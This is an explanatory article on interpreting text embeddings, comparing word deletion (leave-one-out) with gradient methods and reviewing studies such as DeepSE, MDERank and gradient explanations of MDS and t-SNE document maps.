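# Deleting words to explain text embeddings

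## What it means to explain a text embedding

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model produces for a whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The list is the same length for a headline as for a long report, so a computer can compare any two texts by comparing their lists. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a query in meaning, even when they don't share its words. Analysts use them to sort thousands of articles by topic, and chatbots use them to find relevant passages before answering a question.

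A person cannot interpret such a list. It usually holds several hundred to several thousand numbers, and no single number stands for anything a reader would recognise, such as a topic or a tone. If a search engine returns the wrong document, a person cannot tell from the embedding which words were responsible.

The simplest way to find out how much a word affects a text's embedding is to delete the word, embed the text again and measure how far the embedding moves. Researchers call this leave-one-out. It is a form of ablation, which means removing or blanking part of an input to see what depends on it. The two main alternatives are gradients, which use calculus to estimate a word's effect without editing the text, and substitution, which replaces the word with a plausible alternative. Using any of these methods requires knowing how a model produces an embedding and deciding exactly what to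 measure.

### From tokens to one vector

A model called an encoder produces the embedding. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of neural network layers then revises each token's vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". A final step, called pooling, often reduces the token vectors to one vector whose size does not depend on the length of the text (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, 2025).

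The most common form of pooling is a plain average. If the n tokens of a document d end up with the vectors x₁ to xₙ, mean pooling gives

E(d) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, call this averaging the standard approach. Google's current multimodal encoder uses it, according to *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026). *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports that averaging did better than a learned weighting of the tokens, even though the weighting had many more adjustable parameters.

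Other encoders use the vector of a single token. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) use causal attention, so each token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token can draw on the whole text, so the encoder adds a closing marker and uses its vector, which has 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 entries depending on the model. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) uses both designs, with last-token pooling for the Qwen and Jina models and averaging for the Llama-based ones.

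The design matters for what a deletion does. Suppose an encoder uses mean pooling, and suppose for a moment that deleting a one-token word w, with vector x, left all the other token vectors unchanged. A little arithmetic then gives

E(d) − E(d without w) = (x − E(d)) / (n − 1)

A word whose vector lies close to the average would barely move the embedding. The same difference from the average would also have much less effect in a long text, because it is divided by 10 in a text of 11 tokens and by 500 in a text of 501. In a real encoder, deleting a word also changes the other tokens' vectors, because they lose part of their context. With last-token pooling, this change accounts for the whole effect, since the deleted word's own vector never entered the embedding directly. It may account for a large share under mean pooling too. Hara and colleagues found that the token vectors of a text lie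 close together in modern fine-tuned encoders, which should keep x − E(d) small, though they did not test deletions.

### Comparing two texts

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Many applications scale every embedding to length 1. Distance and cosine can then be computed from each other, because ‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b)).

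What counts as a large distance depends on the encoder. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) embedded the sentences of two collections with three widely used models and computed the average distance between pairs of sentences. It settled at around 0.2 for e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet, although the three models perform about equally well in practice. A movement of 0.1 is therefore half the average distance in e5-large but only an eighth of it in all-mpnet. Comparing deletions across encoders requires either comparing rankings of words or rescaling the movements first.

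### Document maps

To get an overview of a collection, analysts often draw a document map, a two-dimensional picture of many embeddings in which nearby points stand for similar texts. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, arranges the points so that their distances, both large and small, match the distances between the embeddings as closely as possible.

A newer method, t-SNE, focuses on keeping neighbours close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, turn the distances between embeddings into probabilities that are high for close neighbours and almost zero for texts far apart. They compute a second set of probabilities from the distances on the map, in proportion to 1 / (1 + distance²), and move the points until the two sets match as closely as possible. The method penalises placing close neighbours far apart much more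 than placing unrelated texts close together, so distances between remote clusters on a t-SNE map mean little.

t-SNE and MDS can give very different pictures of the same texts. In their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The t-SNE map had clear clusters for topics such as mathematics and video games, and smaller ones for individual countries. The MDS map was a fuzzy cloud, because the distances between the embeddings were all similar and no flat arrangement could reproduce them. A map leaves out most of what the embeddings contain, so the reason a point sits where it does on the map may not be the reason its embedding has the values it has.

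### Choosing a number to explain

A classifier is easier to explain than an encoder. If a spam filter gives an email a 93% probability of being spam, one can delete a word and see how the probability changes. Repeating this for each word gives an attribution, a score for how much each word or token contributed to the output. An embedding has no single number to compare in this way. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that the entries of a representation vector, unlike a classifier's outputs, have no known meaning, and that there is no principled way to pick one of them. They instead take the dot product of the original embedding with the embedding of the altered input, which gives a single number. They tested this mainly on autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, and not on text embedding models.

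With deletion, the thing to explain is the embedding shift. For a word w in a document d it is

E(d) − E(d without w)

The edited text, "d without w", is the counterfactual text. The shift in the embedding has as many entries as the embedding, so ranking words requires reducing each shift to a single number. There are several reasonable ways to do this.

In this invented example, the sentence "The river bank flooded" has the embedding (0.80, 0.60). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries instead of two. Deleting "river" leaves "The bank flooded", which has the embedding (0.60, 0.80). Deleting "flooded" instead leaves "The river bank", which has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). A second text, "A walk by the river", has the embedding (1, 0).

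| Invented numbers | Delete "river" | Delete "flooded" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift | (0.20, −0.20) | (−0.16, 0.32) |
| Length of the shift | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Cosine between old and new embedding | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Change in similarity to "A walk by the river" | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Distance moved on a map | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Deleting "flooded" shifts the embedding farther than deleting "river", so "flooded" is the more important word by that measure. The cosine gives the same ranking, as it must when all embeddings have length 1. Without that scaling, the two rankings can differ because the cosine ignores changes in an embedding's length. When the sentence is compared with the second text, "river" is more important, and the scores also show the direction of each word's effect. "River" makes the sentence more like a riverside walk, and "flooded" makes it less so. On the imaginary map, "river"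 is much more important because deleting it puts the sentence among articles about finance.

These rankings are all valid, but they suit different purposes. The length and the cosine suit someone who wants to know what the embedding as a whole depends on. Similarity to a second text suits search, where someone wants to know why a document matched a query. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) also uses similarity to a second text, but instead of deleting words, it replaces short phrases in one sentence with phrases from the other and records how much the cosine rises, for instance from 0.6 to 1.0. Opitz and colleagues caution that a similarity score depends on both texts jointly, so a full explanation would score pairs of words, one from each text, and not just single words.

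Bian, North and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Explanation of Interactive Dimensionality Reduction*, show a keyword's effect as movement on a map. Their system, DeepSE, draws a line from each document to the place where it would land without the keyword. Liu, North and Faust (2024), in *Visualizing Spatial Semantics of Dimensionally Reduced Text Embeddings*, also explain map positions, but with gradients. Both systems used BERT, a 2018 language model that produces poor text embeddings unless it is trained for that purpose. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, measured how well cosine similarities between sentence embeddings tracked human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking. Averaging BERT's token vectors scored 54.81, less than the 61.32 from averaging GloVe vectors, which ignore context. After further training on pairs of sentences, BERT scored 74.89.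 Both map studies tuned BERT to the topics of their documents in some of their examples, but their results are still weak evidence about the encoders of 2026.

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. Words can't be changed by very small amounts, so we compute gradients for the numbers in each word's vector instead. The choice of output matters even more here than with deletion, because one forward pass through the network gives the whole embedding, but one backward pass, which runs the network in reverse, gives the gradients of only one output number. A position on a map has two coordinates and needs two backward passes, while an embedding with 4,096 entries would need 4,096.

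An explanation from any method should be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model depends on. A list of words can look sensible to a reader and still be unfaithful. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no existing method guarantees faithfulness, and they recommend treating different methods as separate pieces of evidence. A claim that an attribution is faithful should also specify which number it explains. In the invented example, a ranking that is correct for the map is wrong for the length of the shift.

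### Out-of-distribution and out-of-sample

Two problems with deletion have similar names and are easy to mix up.

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the model was trained on. Deleting "bank" from "She sat on the bank of the river" leaves "She sat on the of the river", and the encoder may have been trained on few texts like that. The embedding might then change because the sentence is ungrammatical rather than because "bank" is missing. This problem comes from the encoder, so it arises whether or not anyone draws a map.

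Out-of-sample placement means putting a new point on a document map that was computed without it. This can cause problems even when the edited text is fluent and its embedding is sound. MDS and t-SNE compute positions for a particular set of documents and don't produce a formula for placing new ones. One solution is to freeze the existing points and find the best position for the new one, which assumes that adding a point barely moves the others. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, tested this assumption by removing one data point and computing the map again. They also call their approach "leave-one-out", but they leave out a whole data point rather than a word. On simulated, image and cell data, the rest of the map changed by 4 to 7% with 1,000 points and by 3 to 4% with 5,000. Freezing the map therefore looks like a fair approximation,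 at least for data of those kinds. They also found that t-SNE maps have breaks, where a slight change in the input moves a point across a gap from one cluster to another. A deletion that hardly alters an embedding could therefore move its point a long way on the map.

Researchers disagree about whether out-of-sample placement is a problem or a remedy. Liu, North and Faust count it against DeepSE because the new point may not end up where it belongs. Bian and colleagues suggested it as a way to reduce the distortion that the edited documents themselves introduce into a map. Either way, measuring the shift in the embedding itself instead of on the map removes the problem, but the out-of-distribution problem remains.

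Four points remain in dispute. Critics of deletion argue that a text with words missing is unlike the text the encoder was trained on, so its embedding is a poor guide to the missing word's effect. When a word appears several times, it is unclear whether to delete one occurrence or all of them. It is also unclear whether deletion and gradients pick out the same words when both explain the same output of the same encoder. Finally, every deletion requires another forward pass, and opinions differ on whether the method therefore takes too much computation for long documents and large collections.

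## The case for deleting words and embedding the text again

Supporters of deletion value it because it is a real experiment on the encoder. The encoder processes the shortened text like any other and produces the embedding that a search engine would have stored if the author had left the word out. Deletion therefore measures how far the embedding shifts, whereas a gradient estimates it. Critics can still dispute what caused the shift.

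Deletion also works without access to the encoder's internals. Many companies offer encoders only as online services that take in text and return an embedding, so customers cannot compute gradients. In *VISTA*, Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for removing tokens one at a time to find which parts of a chatbot prompt matter most. They add that methods that run a network in reverse nearly double the memory required.

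The result is also easy to understand, even for someone who has never heard of a vector: "Without the word 'smoking', this article would sit over there." A sceptic can check it by deleting the word and embedding the text again.

### Origins in document classification

Before modern text encoders existed, researchers explained document classifiers by deleting words. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied classifiers used in online advertising. Advertisers don't want their ads next to pornography or hate speech, so advertising companies use classifiers to label web pages. When a classifier blocks a page, a client may ask why, and a developer may need to know whether the block was a mistake.

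Earlier methods gave every word a score. Martens and Provost thought this was of little use for documents, because a vocabulary can run to millions of words and even the highest scores don't reveal which combination of words tipped the decision. They instead defined an explanation as a minimal set of words. For a classifier C and a document D, a set of words E explains the decision if

C(D without E) ≠ C(D)

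and removing only some of the words in E would leave the decision unchanged. For one page that the classifier had labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" looks out of place until one remembers that many adult sites open with a page welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. To find such sets, the algorithm removes each word on its own, records how much the classifier's score changes, and then extends the most promising removals with further words. The sets typically contained about a dozen words.

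Two features of this setting don't carry over to text embeddings. First, the classifiers treated a document as a bag of words, a list of word counts that ignores order. Removing all occurrences of a word just sets its count to zero. Modern encoders take word order into account, so deleting a word can also affect the embedding by breaking the grammar. Second, an embedding has no class that could change, so the search for a minimal set needs a different stopping point. For a search engine, the goal could be to find the smallest set of words whose removal drops a document out of the top ten results.

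In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained three neural networks that read words in sequence to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. For each word they erased, they measured the relative change in the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, averaged over all the test sentences containing the word. In the most accurate network, "masterpiece" had the largest effect, followed by "sweetest" and "dreadful".

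Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. "The smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is high praise, but "bonehead" pushed the network towards a negative classification. Li and colleagues used such cases to find the kinds of sentence the network handled badly, such as ironic ones and ones about what a film should have been. Similarly, if a person already knows that two texts should match, deleting words from one and embedding it again can show which words wrongly lower their similarity.

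Li and colleagues also erased single entries of the word vectors fed into their networks. With GloVe vectors, one entry, related to how common a word is, dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, a second entry became dominant. Removing both and retraining didn't lower performance, because the networks could get the same information from other entries. Erasure therefore shows what a particular trained model uses, and another model might do equally well using something else.

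### DeepSE: showing deletions on a document map

Bian and colleagues brought word removal to document maps in 2021. In DeepSE, an analyst first drags a few documents into groups on the map. The system tunes BERT to reflect those groups and draws the map again, and the analyst then wants to know what BERT has learned. The explanation takes five steps:

1. The system removes one keyword from a document to make a counterfactual text, and repeats this for other keywords. To keep the running time short, it only tries the words that receive the most attention inside BERT.
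2. It embeds each counterfactual text with the tuned BERT.
3. It places the documents and the counterfactual texts on the map.
4. It looks for edits that make a small change to the data and a large change to the position on the map. By default it keeps one edit per document, and it lists the top five for a document that the analyst selects.
5. It draws a small grey dot where the counterfactual text lands and a dotted red line connecting it to the document. The label on the line is the missing keyword.

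An analyst can read the line from the document to the grey dot to see where the document would go without the keyword, or in the other direction to see where the keyword pulls it. The grey dot is easy to mistake for the document's position before the analyst rearranged the map.

In step 4, Bian and colleagues want a small distance between the original and the edited data, and a large distance between their positions on the map. If the first distance counts words, it is the same for every one-word deletion and does not affect the choice. If it compares embeddings, the system will favour words whose deletion barely shifts the embedding but moves the point a long way on the map. Some of those movements may come from the map rather than the encoder.

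Bian and colleagues demonstrated DeepSE in two case studies. In the first, a medical researcher explored 61 articles from a public collection of COVID-19 research. At first, the articles were mixed together on the map. The researcher moved 12 of them into four groups, for cancer, chronic kidney disease, neurological disorders and smoking, and the new map had four clear clusters. Almost all the grey dots lay closer to the centre than their documents did, which suggested that particular words were pulling the documents outwards. In the smoking cluster, those words were "smoking" and "smoker". The researcher concluded that the model had captured the four groups, and also spotted an article about the virus itself that belonged to none of them.

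The second case study used 42 fictional intelligence reports about a terrorist plot, written to train analysts. The analyst began by grouping reports that mentioned explosives. The words that held this cluster together included "missiles", "mines", "bombs" and "radioactive". The analyst then became interested in a possible attack near New York City and regrouped the reports by location. Six reports formed a new cluster, whose main words were "bergen", "york" and "queens". One report, "fbi22", moved from the weapons cluster to the New York cluster.

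Neither case study measured faithfulness. Bian and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they made sense to an analyst, who had just taught the model the same topics that the explanations named. A method that picked out topical words from each cluster might have seemed just as convincing. The "fbi22" example is slightly better evidence, because the explanation changed with the model while the report's text stayed the same. The method was therefore not merely listing the report's most striking words. But this is a single document, and the encoder was a tuned BERT.

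### MDERank: finding keyphrases by masking them

*MDERank* (2021), by Zhang and colleagues, reports quantitative results on keyphrase extraction, the task of picking out the few phrases that best sum up a document. Researchers can score a method by comparing the phrases it picks with those that people chose.

EmbedRank, an earlier method from *Simple Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction using Sentence Embeddings* (Bennani-Smires, Musat and colleagues, 2018), embeds the document and each candidate phrase separately, then ranks the phrases by cosine similarity to the document. Zhang and colleagues saw two problems with this. A phrase of two or three words is so much shorter than a document that the two embeddings are hard to compare, which in practice favours longer phrases. The encoder also receives the phrase without its context.

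MDERank compares the document with an edited version of itself. It works as follows:

1. Collect the candidate phrases, which are mostly nouns with any adjectives in front of them.
2. For each candidate, replace all its occurrences with a mask, a placeholder that BERT encountered during training. A phrase of three tokens gets three masks, so the document stays the same length.
3. Embed the masked document.
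4. Compute the cosine similarity between the original and masked documents. The candidate with the lowest similarity ranks first.

This is masking rather than strict deletion, but the reasoning is the same. If a phrase is important, the embedding should change a lot without it.

EmbedRank finds the phrase that most resembles the document, while MDERank finds the phrase that the document's embedding depends on most. Under mean pooling, the two methods could give roughly opposite rankings, because a word whose vector is close to the average resembles the document most, but deleting it may barely change the embedding.

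Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on six collections with the same BERT model. They reported F1@5, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a method's top five phrases that are on the human list with the share of the human list that those five phrases cover. The scores look low partly because five phrases can't cover a long list. SemEval2017 has about 17 human keyphrases per document, so even a perfect method would score about 45 on it.

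| Collection | Average words per document | EmbedRank with BERT | MDERank with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspec | 122 | 28.92 | 26.17 |
| SemEval2017 | 170 | 20.03 | 22.81 |
| SemEval2010 | 190 | 10.46 | 12.95 |
| DUC2001 | 725 | 8.12 | 13.05 |
| NUS | 7,702 | 3.75 | 15.24 |
| Krapivin | 8,545 | 4.05 | 11.78 |
| Average | | 12.56 | 17.00 |

MDERank also beat the best earlier method, SIFRank, which averaged 15.31. More than 70% of its total lead over EmbedRank comes from NUS and Krapivin, two datasets of long documents. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting the NUS papers to different sizes. Between the first 128 words and the first 512, EmbedRank's score fell from 8.76 to 3.75, while MDERank's rose from 12.86 to 15.24. Comparing a document with a masked copy of itself seems to work well even as the text gets longer.

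Part of MDERank's lead depends on the settings, however. Both methods built the document embedding by max pooling, which takes the largest value in each position across all the tokens. When Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the token vectors from BERT's third layer, EmbedRank did much better on DUC2001, scoring 16.19, which was higher than MDERank's score there with any setting they tried. With those settings, MDERank's lead across all six collections was 3.7 points instead of 4.4. The lead also almost disappeared when MDERank masked only the first occurrence of each phrase, so much of it may come from how often a phrase appears.

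Even a large lead would be only indirect evidence about the embedding. People choose keyphrases to summarise a document for other people, without knowing what the encoder depends on. If an encoder's embeddings depended heavily on a journal's copyright notice, a faithful method would rank the notice first and lose points for it.

Other results from Zhang and colleagues show that the score can change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Because the human keyphrases in Inspec tend to be long, the researchers moved all the one-word candidates to the end of MDERank's list. This raised the score on Inspec from 26.17 to 29.71 without changing any embeddings. They also trained a version of BERT so that masking a likely keyphrase would shift the embedding more than masking another phrase. The average across the six collections rose from 17.00 to 18.70 because the phrases that most affected the embedding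 were now closer to the ones annotators chose. The masking procedure was the same, and there is no reason to think it described the new encoder more accurately than the old one.

Some human keyphrases also can't be found by editing the text, because they don't appear in it. Bennani-Smires and colleagues found that this was true of 22% of the keyphrases in Inspec and 14% in NUS.

The results do show that the shifts carry information. If the shifts were mostly noise, ranking phrases by them would not outperform methods designed for the task. But the encoder was again BERT, not a text embedding model.

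### Interpreting the shift

A small shift doesn't necessarily mean a word matters little to the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence encoder. Two long sentences about research grants differed only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine similarity was 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98, even though the two now contradicted each other.

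Deleting "not" from a sentence could barely move its embedding, even though the word is important to the sentence's meaning. The small movement would correctly show that the word has little effect on the encoder. Opitz and colleagues cite several studies in which similarity models failed to take enough account of negation. In one of them, most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. A supporter of deletion would say that an explanation should expose this kind of weakness.

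Ahmed and colleagues try to capture more of the shift by splitting it into parts. They represent a prompt as the sum of its GloVe word vectors, so removing a token means subtracting its vector. One score measures how much the sum changes direction, another measures how much it changes length, and a third gives extra weight to a token whose entries have the opposite sign to those of the sum. They introduce the third score partly to catch words like "not", which they expect to score low on the other two. But they multiply the three scores together, so a word with two low scores will usually have a low combined score. Their method also never runs a modern encoder, so the scores can't show how a language model or a text embedding model would respond to losing a word.

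Another approach is to look at how the shift changes a text's neighbours. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, developed this for classifiers because a neural network can be highly confident about meaningless text, so a drop in confidence may be a poor guide to a word's importance. Their method saves the network's internal representation of every training example. For a new text, it finds the 75 most similar examples at each layer and calculates the share that belong to the predicted class. A word's importance is how far this share falls when the word is deleted.

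On film reviews averaging 20 words, the neighbour method highlighted 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for gradients. It was also less likely to treat usually negative words as negative when they appeared in positive phrases. Wallace and colleagues made 66 positive sentences with phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words from most negative (1) to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 with ordinary leave-one-out and 7.9 with the neighbour method.

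These results match how people read the sentences, but that doesn't make them more faithful to the network. Its confidence tended to rise when "terribly" was deleted, so ordinary leave-one-out may have exposed a real flaw. A better test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that certain words in the second sentence give away the answer. "Nobody", for example, is a strong sign of a contradiction. The neighbour method ranked "nobody" as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. It also ranked most of the other giveaway words highly, while ordinary leave-one-out often ranked them as low as fifth or sixth.

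The neighbour method had trouble with repetition. If a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting any one of them leaves the other three, so the neighbours stay the same and no word seems to matter. Martens and Provost's minimal sets avoid this because a set can include all four, but finding such a set requires testing combinations of words.

With text embeddings, the neighbour method wouldn't need classes. One could list the ten documents closest to a text, delete a word, and count how many of the ten change. Unlike a distance, this count has the same meaning for every encoder. It is also easy to explain to a user, for example as "without this word, the article would be grouped with articles about finance". But the count depends on the collection. A tiny shift in the embedding could replace all ten neighbours in a collection of near-identical news stories, while a large shift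 might replace none if documents are few and far apart. Wallace and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Deletion in work from 2025 and 2026

Deletion is still used, though it isn't a standard way to explain text embeddings. Opitz and colleagues sort the existing methods into three families, and none of the methods they list explains a similarity by deleting words. The first family builds embeddings whose parts have a known meaning, the second matches the tokens or statements of two texts, and the third traces a similarity score back through the network to the input.

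The closest recent example comes from communications engineering. Ghasvarianjahromi, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure*, study what happens when part of a search query gets lost on its way to a search engine, for instance over a poor wireless connection. They score each token by removing it and embedding the shortened query, and then send more copies of the important tokens. They report that this makes retrieval more reliable, including with embeddings and real data.

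This test is more practical than asking whether an explanation looks sensible. It suggests that the effect of deleting one token helps predict what happens when several are deleted from a query at random. But it can't show whether deletion measures a word's contribution to meaning, because the test itself consists of deletions. If the encoder handled broken grammar poorly, that would affect both the scores and the outcome.

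Researchers also use leave-one-out on language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one earlier word from the reasoning and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change. A word counts as a "pivot" only if the change is large, the model's top choice for the next token also changes, and either the old or the new top choice is the token the model actually wrote. A similar precaution would make sense for embedding models, because a large shift in an embedding may not matter to someone using a search engine unless it also changes which documents come up.

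Deletion may be particularly useful for finding words with unexpected effects. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes "sticky tokens", which distort the similarity between texts when inserted repeatedly. One of them, in the encoder ST5-base, is "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work". The study inserts tokens but treats deletion as the same process in reverse. If that is right, deleting a sticky token from a document should reveal its effect, whereas a person looking for important words would probably overlook it.

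Other researchers have moved away from words as the unit of explanation. *Xetrieval* (2026) observes that a search score can depend on a document's central message or its possible uses. The method generates descriptions of the document that bring out such aspects, then breaks the descriptions' embeddings down into features that it can label in plain language. An explanation can then name a theme that a query and a document share. Deleting one word at a time may miss such a theme, because a document can express its central message in many places and keep it when any single word is gone.

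## The case for using gradients instead

Gradients can be computed without deleting any words from the text. Liu, North and Faust argued in 2024 that this makes them a better way to explain a document map, and they presented their method as an improvement on DeepSE.

### Three objections to DeepSE

Liu, North and Faust first object that DeepSE removes every instance of a word at once and measures the combined effect. An article about pollution might mention a river bank in one paragraph and the bank that financed a chemical plant in another, and DeepSE would give both uses of "bank" a single score. A gradient gives each occurrence its own score. They add that removing a word throughout changes what the document means, so the new position may belong to a different document.

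They also object to DeepSE's out-of-sample placement. MDS positions every document in relation to all the others, so an edited document added to the map later may not land where MDS would have put it if it had been included from the start. Gradients come from the calculation that produced the map, so they don't require a new point.

The last objection is that DeepSE requires more computation. It has to embed a new text for every deletion, while the gradient method needs only two backward passes per document.

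The first two objections apply to choices DeepSE made. Another deletion method could delete a single occurrence of a word, or measure the shift in the embedding instead of on the map. Liu, North and Faust also describe DeepSE's explanations as similar to their own, so they argue that gradients are a sounder way to get such explanations and take less computation, not that DeepSE picks the wrong words.

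### Calculating gradients through a map

The method builds on *DimReader* (2017), which Faust developed with other colleagues to explain maps of tabular data, such as a table of houses with columns for price and floor area. *DimReader* calculates how each point on the map would move if the values in a column rose slightly, and draws the results as lines across the map, like the axis lines of an ordinary chart.

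*DimReader* gets these derivatives through forward-mode automatic differentiation, which replaces each number in the calculation with a pair containing the number and its rate of change. Suppose the calculation squares an input of 3. The input becomes the pair (3, 1) and the result is (9, 6), which means the output is 9 and is rising six times as fast as the input. Each run follows a change in one input, which is manageable for a table with a few columns but not for documents with hundreds of words. The software libraries that run text encoders also don't accept such pairs.

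Liu, North and Faust use backward mode instead, which needs one run for each map coordinate, however many words the document has. The method has three steps:

1. Embed the documents and compute the map, while the software records every operation.
2. Trace the document's horizontal coordinate back to its words, then do the same for the vertical coordinate.
3. Collect the derivatives in a table with two rows, one for each coordinate, and a column for each word.

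Step 2 works only if every operation between the words and the map is differentiable and visible to the software. Encoders already meet this condition, but standard map-making programs don't, so the researchers adapted existing code for MDS and t-SNE to run in the same library as BERT. The derivative then combines two effects:

∂v/∂w = (∂v/∂E) × (∂E/∂w)

Here w is the word, E is the document's embedding and v is its position on the map. A word can have a large effect on the embedding and still score close to zero if the map leaves out the part of the embedding that the word affects.

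Each column of the table is an arrow on the map. Its direction shows which way the word pulls the document, and its length shows how strongly:

magnitude = √((∂x/∂w)² + (∂y/∂w)²)

A word with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.4 has a magnitude of 0.5. Liu, North and Faust found the directions inconsistent from case to case, so their system uses only the magnitudes. It can show that "smoking" matters to an article's position, but it doesn't show a direction, as DeepSE's lines do, so a reader can't tell whether the word pulls the article towards the smoking cluster or away from it.

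### Reducing a word's gradient to one number

The formula treats ∂x/∂w as a single number. But a word's vector has hundreds of entries, so the derivative of one coordinate with respect to one word does too. Liu, North and Faust don't explain how they reduce these entries to one number, and the choice can change the ranking. The following invented example uses vectors with two entries.

| Invented numbers | "river" | "flooded" |
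|---|---|---|
| Word vector | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient of the horizontal coordinate | (3, −3) | (2, 2) |
| Length of the gradient | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Sum of the gradient's entries | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient times word vector | 3 | 0 |

"River" is more important than "flooded" if we measure importance by the length of the gradient, but if we use the sum of the gradient's entries, "river" has no effect and "flooded" has a large one.

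All three options are in use. The survey *Explainability in Practice* (2025) describes methods that highlight the tokens with the largest gradients. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) mentions sums and averages, but multiplies the gradient by the word vector minus the average of all the word vectors. This discards any part of the gradient at right angles to that difference, a part described there as having no simple interpretation. The model in that study was a classifier, not a text embedding model.

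Multiplying the gradient by the word vector comes closest to deletion. The product estimates how much the output would change if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. But a word with a zero vector still takes up a place in the text, whereas deletion makes the text shorter. The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the most disruptive small change in the vector. The sum of the gradient's entries measures the effect of raising every entry of the vector by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to adding or removing a word. If Liu, North and Faust used sums or averages, that might be why the directions were inconsistent.

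### Three demonstrations

The system shades the words of a selected document by magnitude in a heatmap and labels each point with its most influential word. For the whole collection, it spreads a word cloud across the map. By default, it takes the 20 words with the largest magnitudes in each document, groups the documents that share a word, and prints the word at the group's average position, giving more weight to documents that use the word more often.

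A word's place in the cloud therefore depends on which documents contain it, not on the direction of its gradients. The system also filters out words that appear only once in a document. Both steps favour topical words, so a cloud might look sensible even if the magnitudes were noisy.

Liu, North and Faust tried the system in three scenarios. The first compared two encoders on COVID-19 articles about the same four topics as in DeepSE's case study. With BERT as originally trained, the map mixed the topics together and the words in the cloud formed no pattern. After they tuned BERT to separate the topics, the map had four clusters with the words "smoking", "neurological", "kidney" and "cancer". The most influential words in one article changed from "religion" and "COVID" to "smoking" and "smoke". The explanation changed with the encoder, as it did for "fbi22" in DeepSE, but the words that looked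 right again matched the topics the researchers had just trained the encoder to separate.

The second scenario compared MDS and t-SNE on BBC news articles about sport and technology. Both clouds featured "tennis" and "Microsoft", but "tennis" stood out more on the t-SNE map, while narrower words such as "slovakia" and "champion" were more prominent on the MDS map. Liu, North and Faust conclude that MDS captured more local features of the sports articles. They don't explain this result, which is surprising because t-SNE is the method designed to preserve close neighbours. The scenario shows that the scores depend on the map as well as the encoder.

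In the third scenario, the researchers replaced the gradients with attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others inside BERT. The attention weights picked out the same words for MDS and t-SNE because BERT computes the weights before either method draws a map. This is a good reason not to explain a map with attention, but it is not an argument against DeepSE, which measures movement on the map, as the gradients do.

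### Evaluation since 2024

None of the scenarios measured faithfulness, and later work from the same group has not measured it either. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Explaining and Steering Embedding Projections for Visual Analytics* (2026), presents the gradient method as the first of four ways to make maps easier to understand and control. It includes quantitative evaluations and a user study, but the related 2026 papers evaluate other methods. *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections* (Liu, Krokos and colleagues, 2026) is about rearranging a map to suit an analyst's purposes.

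The user study appears in another paper, *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026). Ten people compared three explanations for each of eight patterns on a map of online news posts, such as a cluster or an isolated document. The language model GPT-4o wrote two of the explanations, one using document summaries and the documents' positions on the map, and the other using only the summaries. The third was a list of seven keywords. In the 80 comparisons, participants ranked the explanation with map positions first 64 times, the one without them 16 times, and the keywords never. One participant complained of having to "guess the topic" from the keywords.

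The keywords came from word frequencies, so the study didn't test gradients. But gradients and deletion also usually produce a list of words, and the result suggests that readers may find such a list hard to use even if it is accurate. The preferred explanations came from GPT-4o, which had no information about how the encoder processed the documents, so they could be helpful and still be wrong about why a document sat apart from the others.

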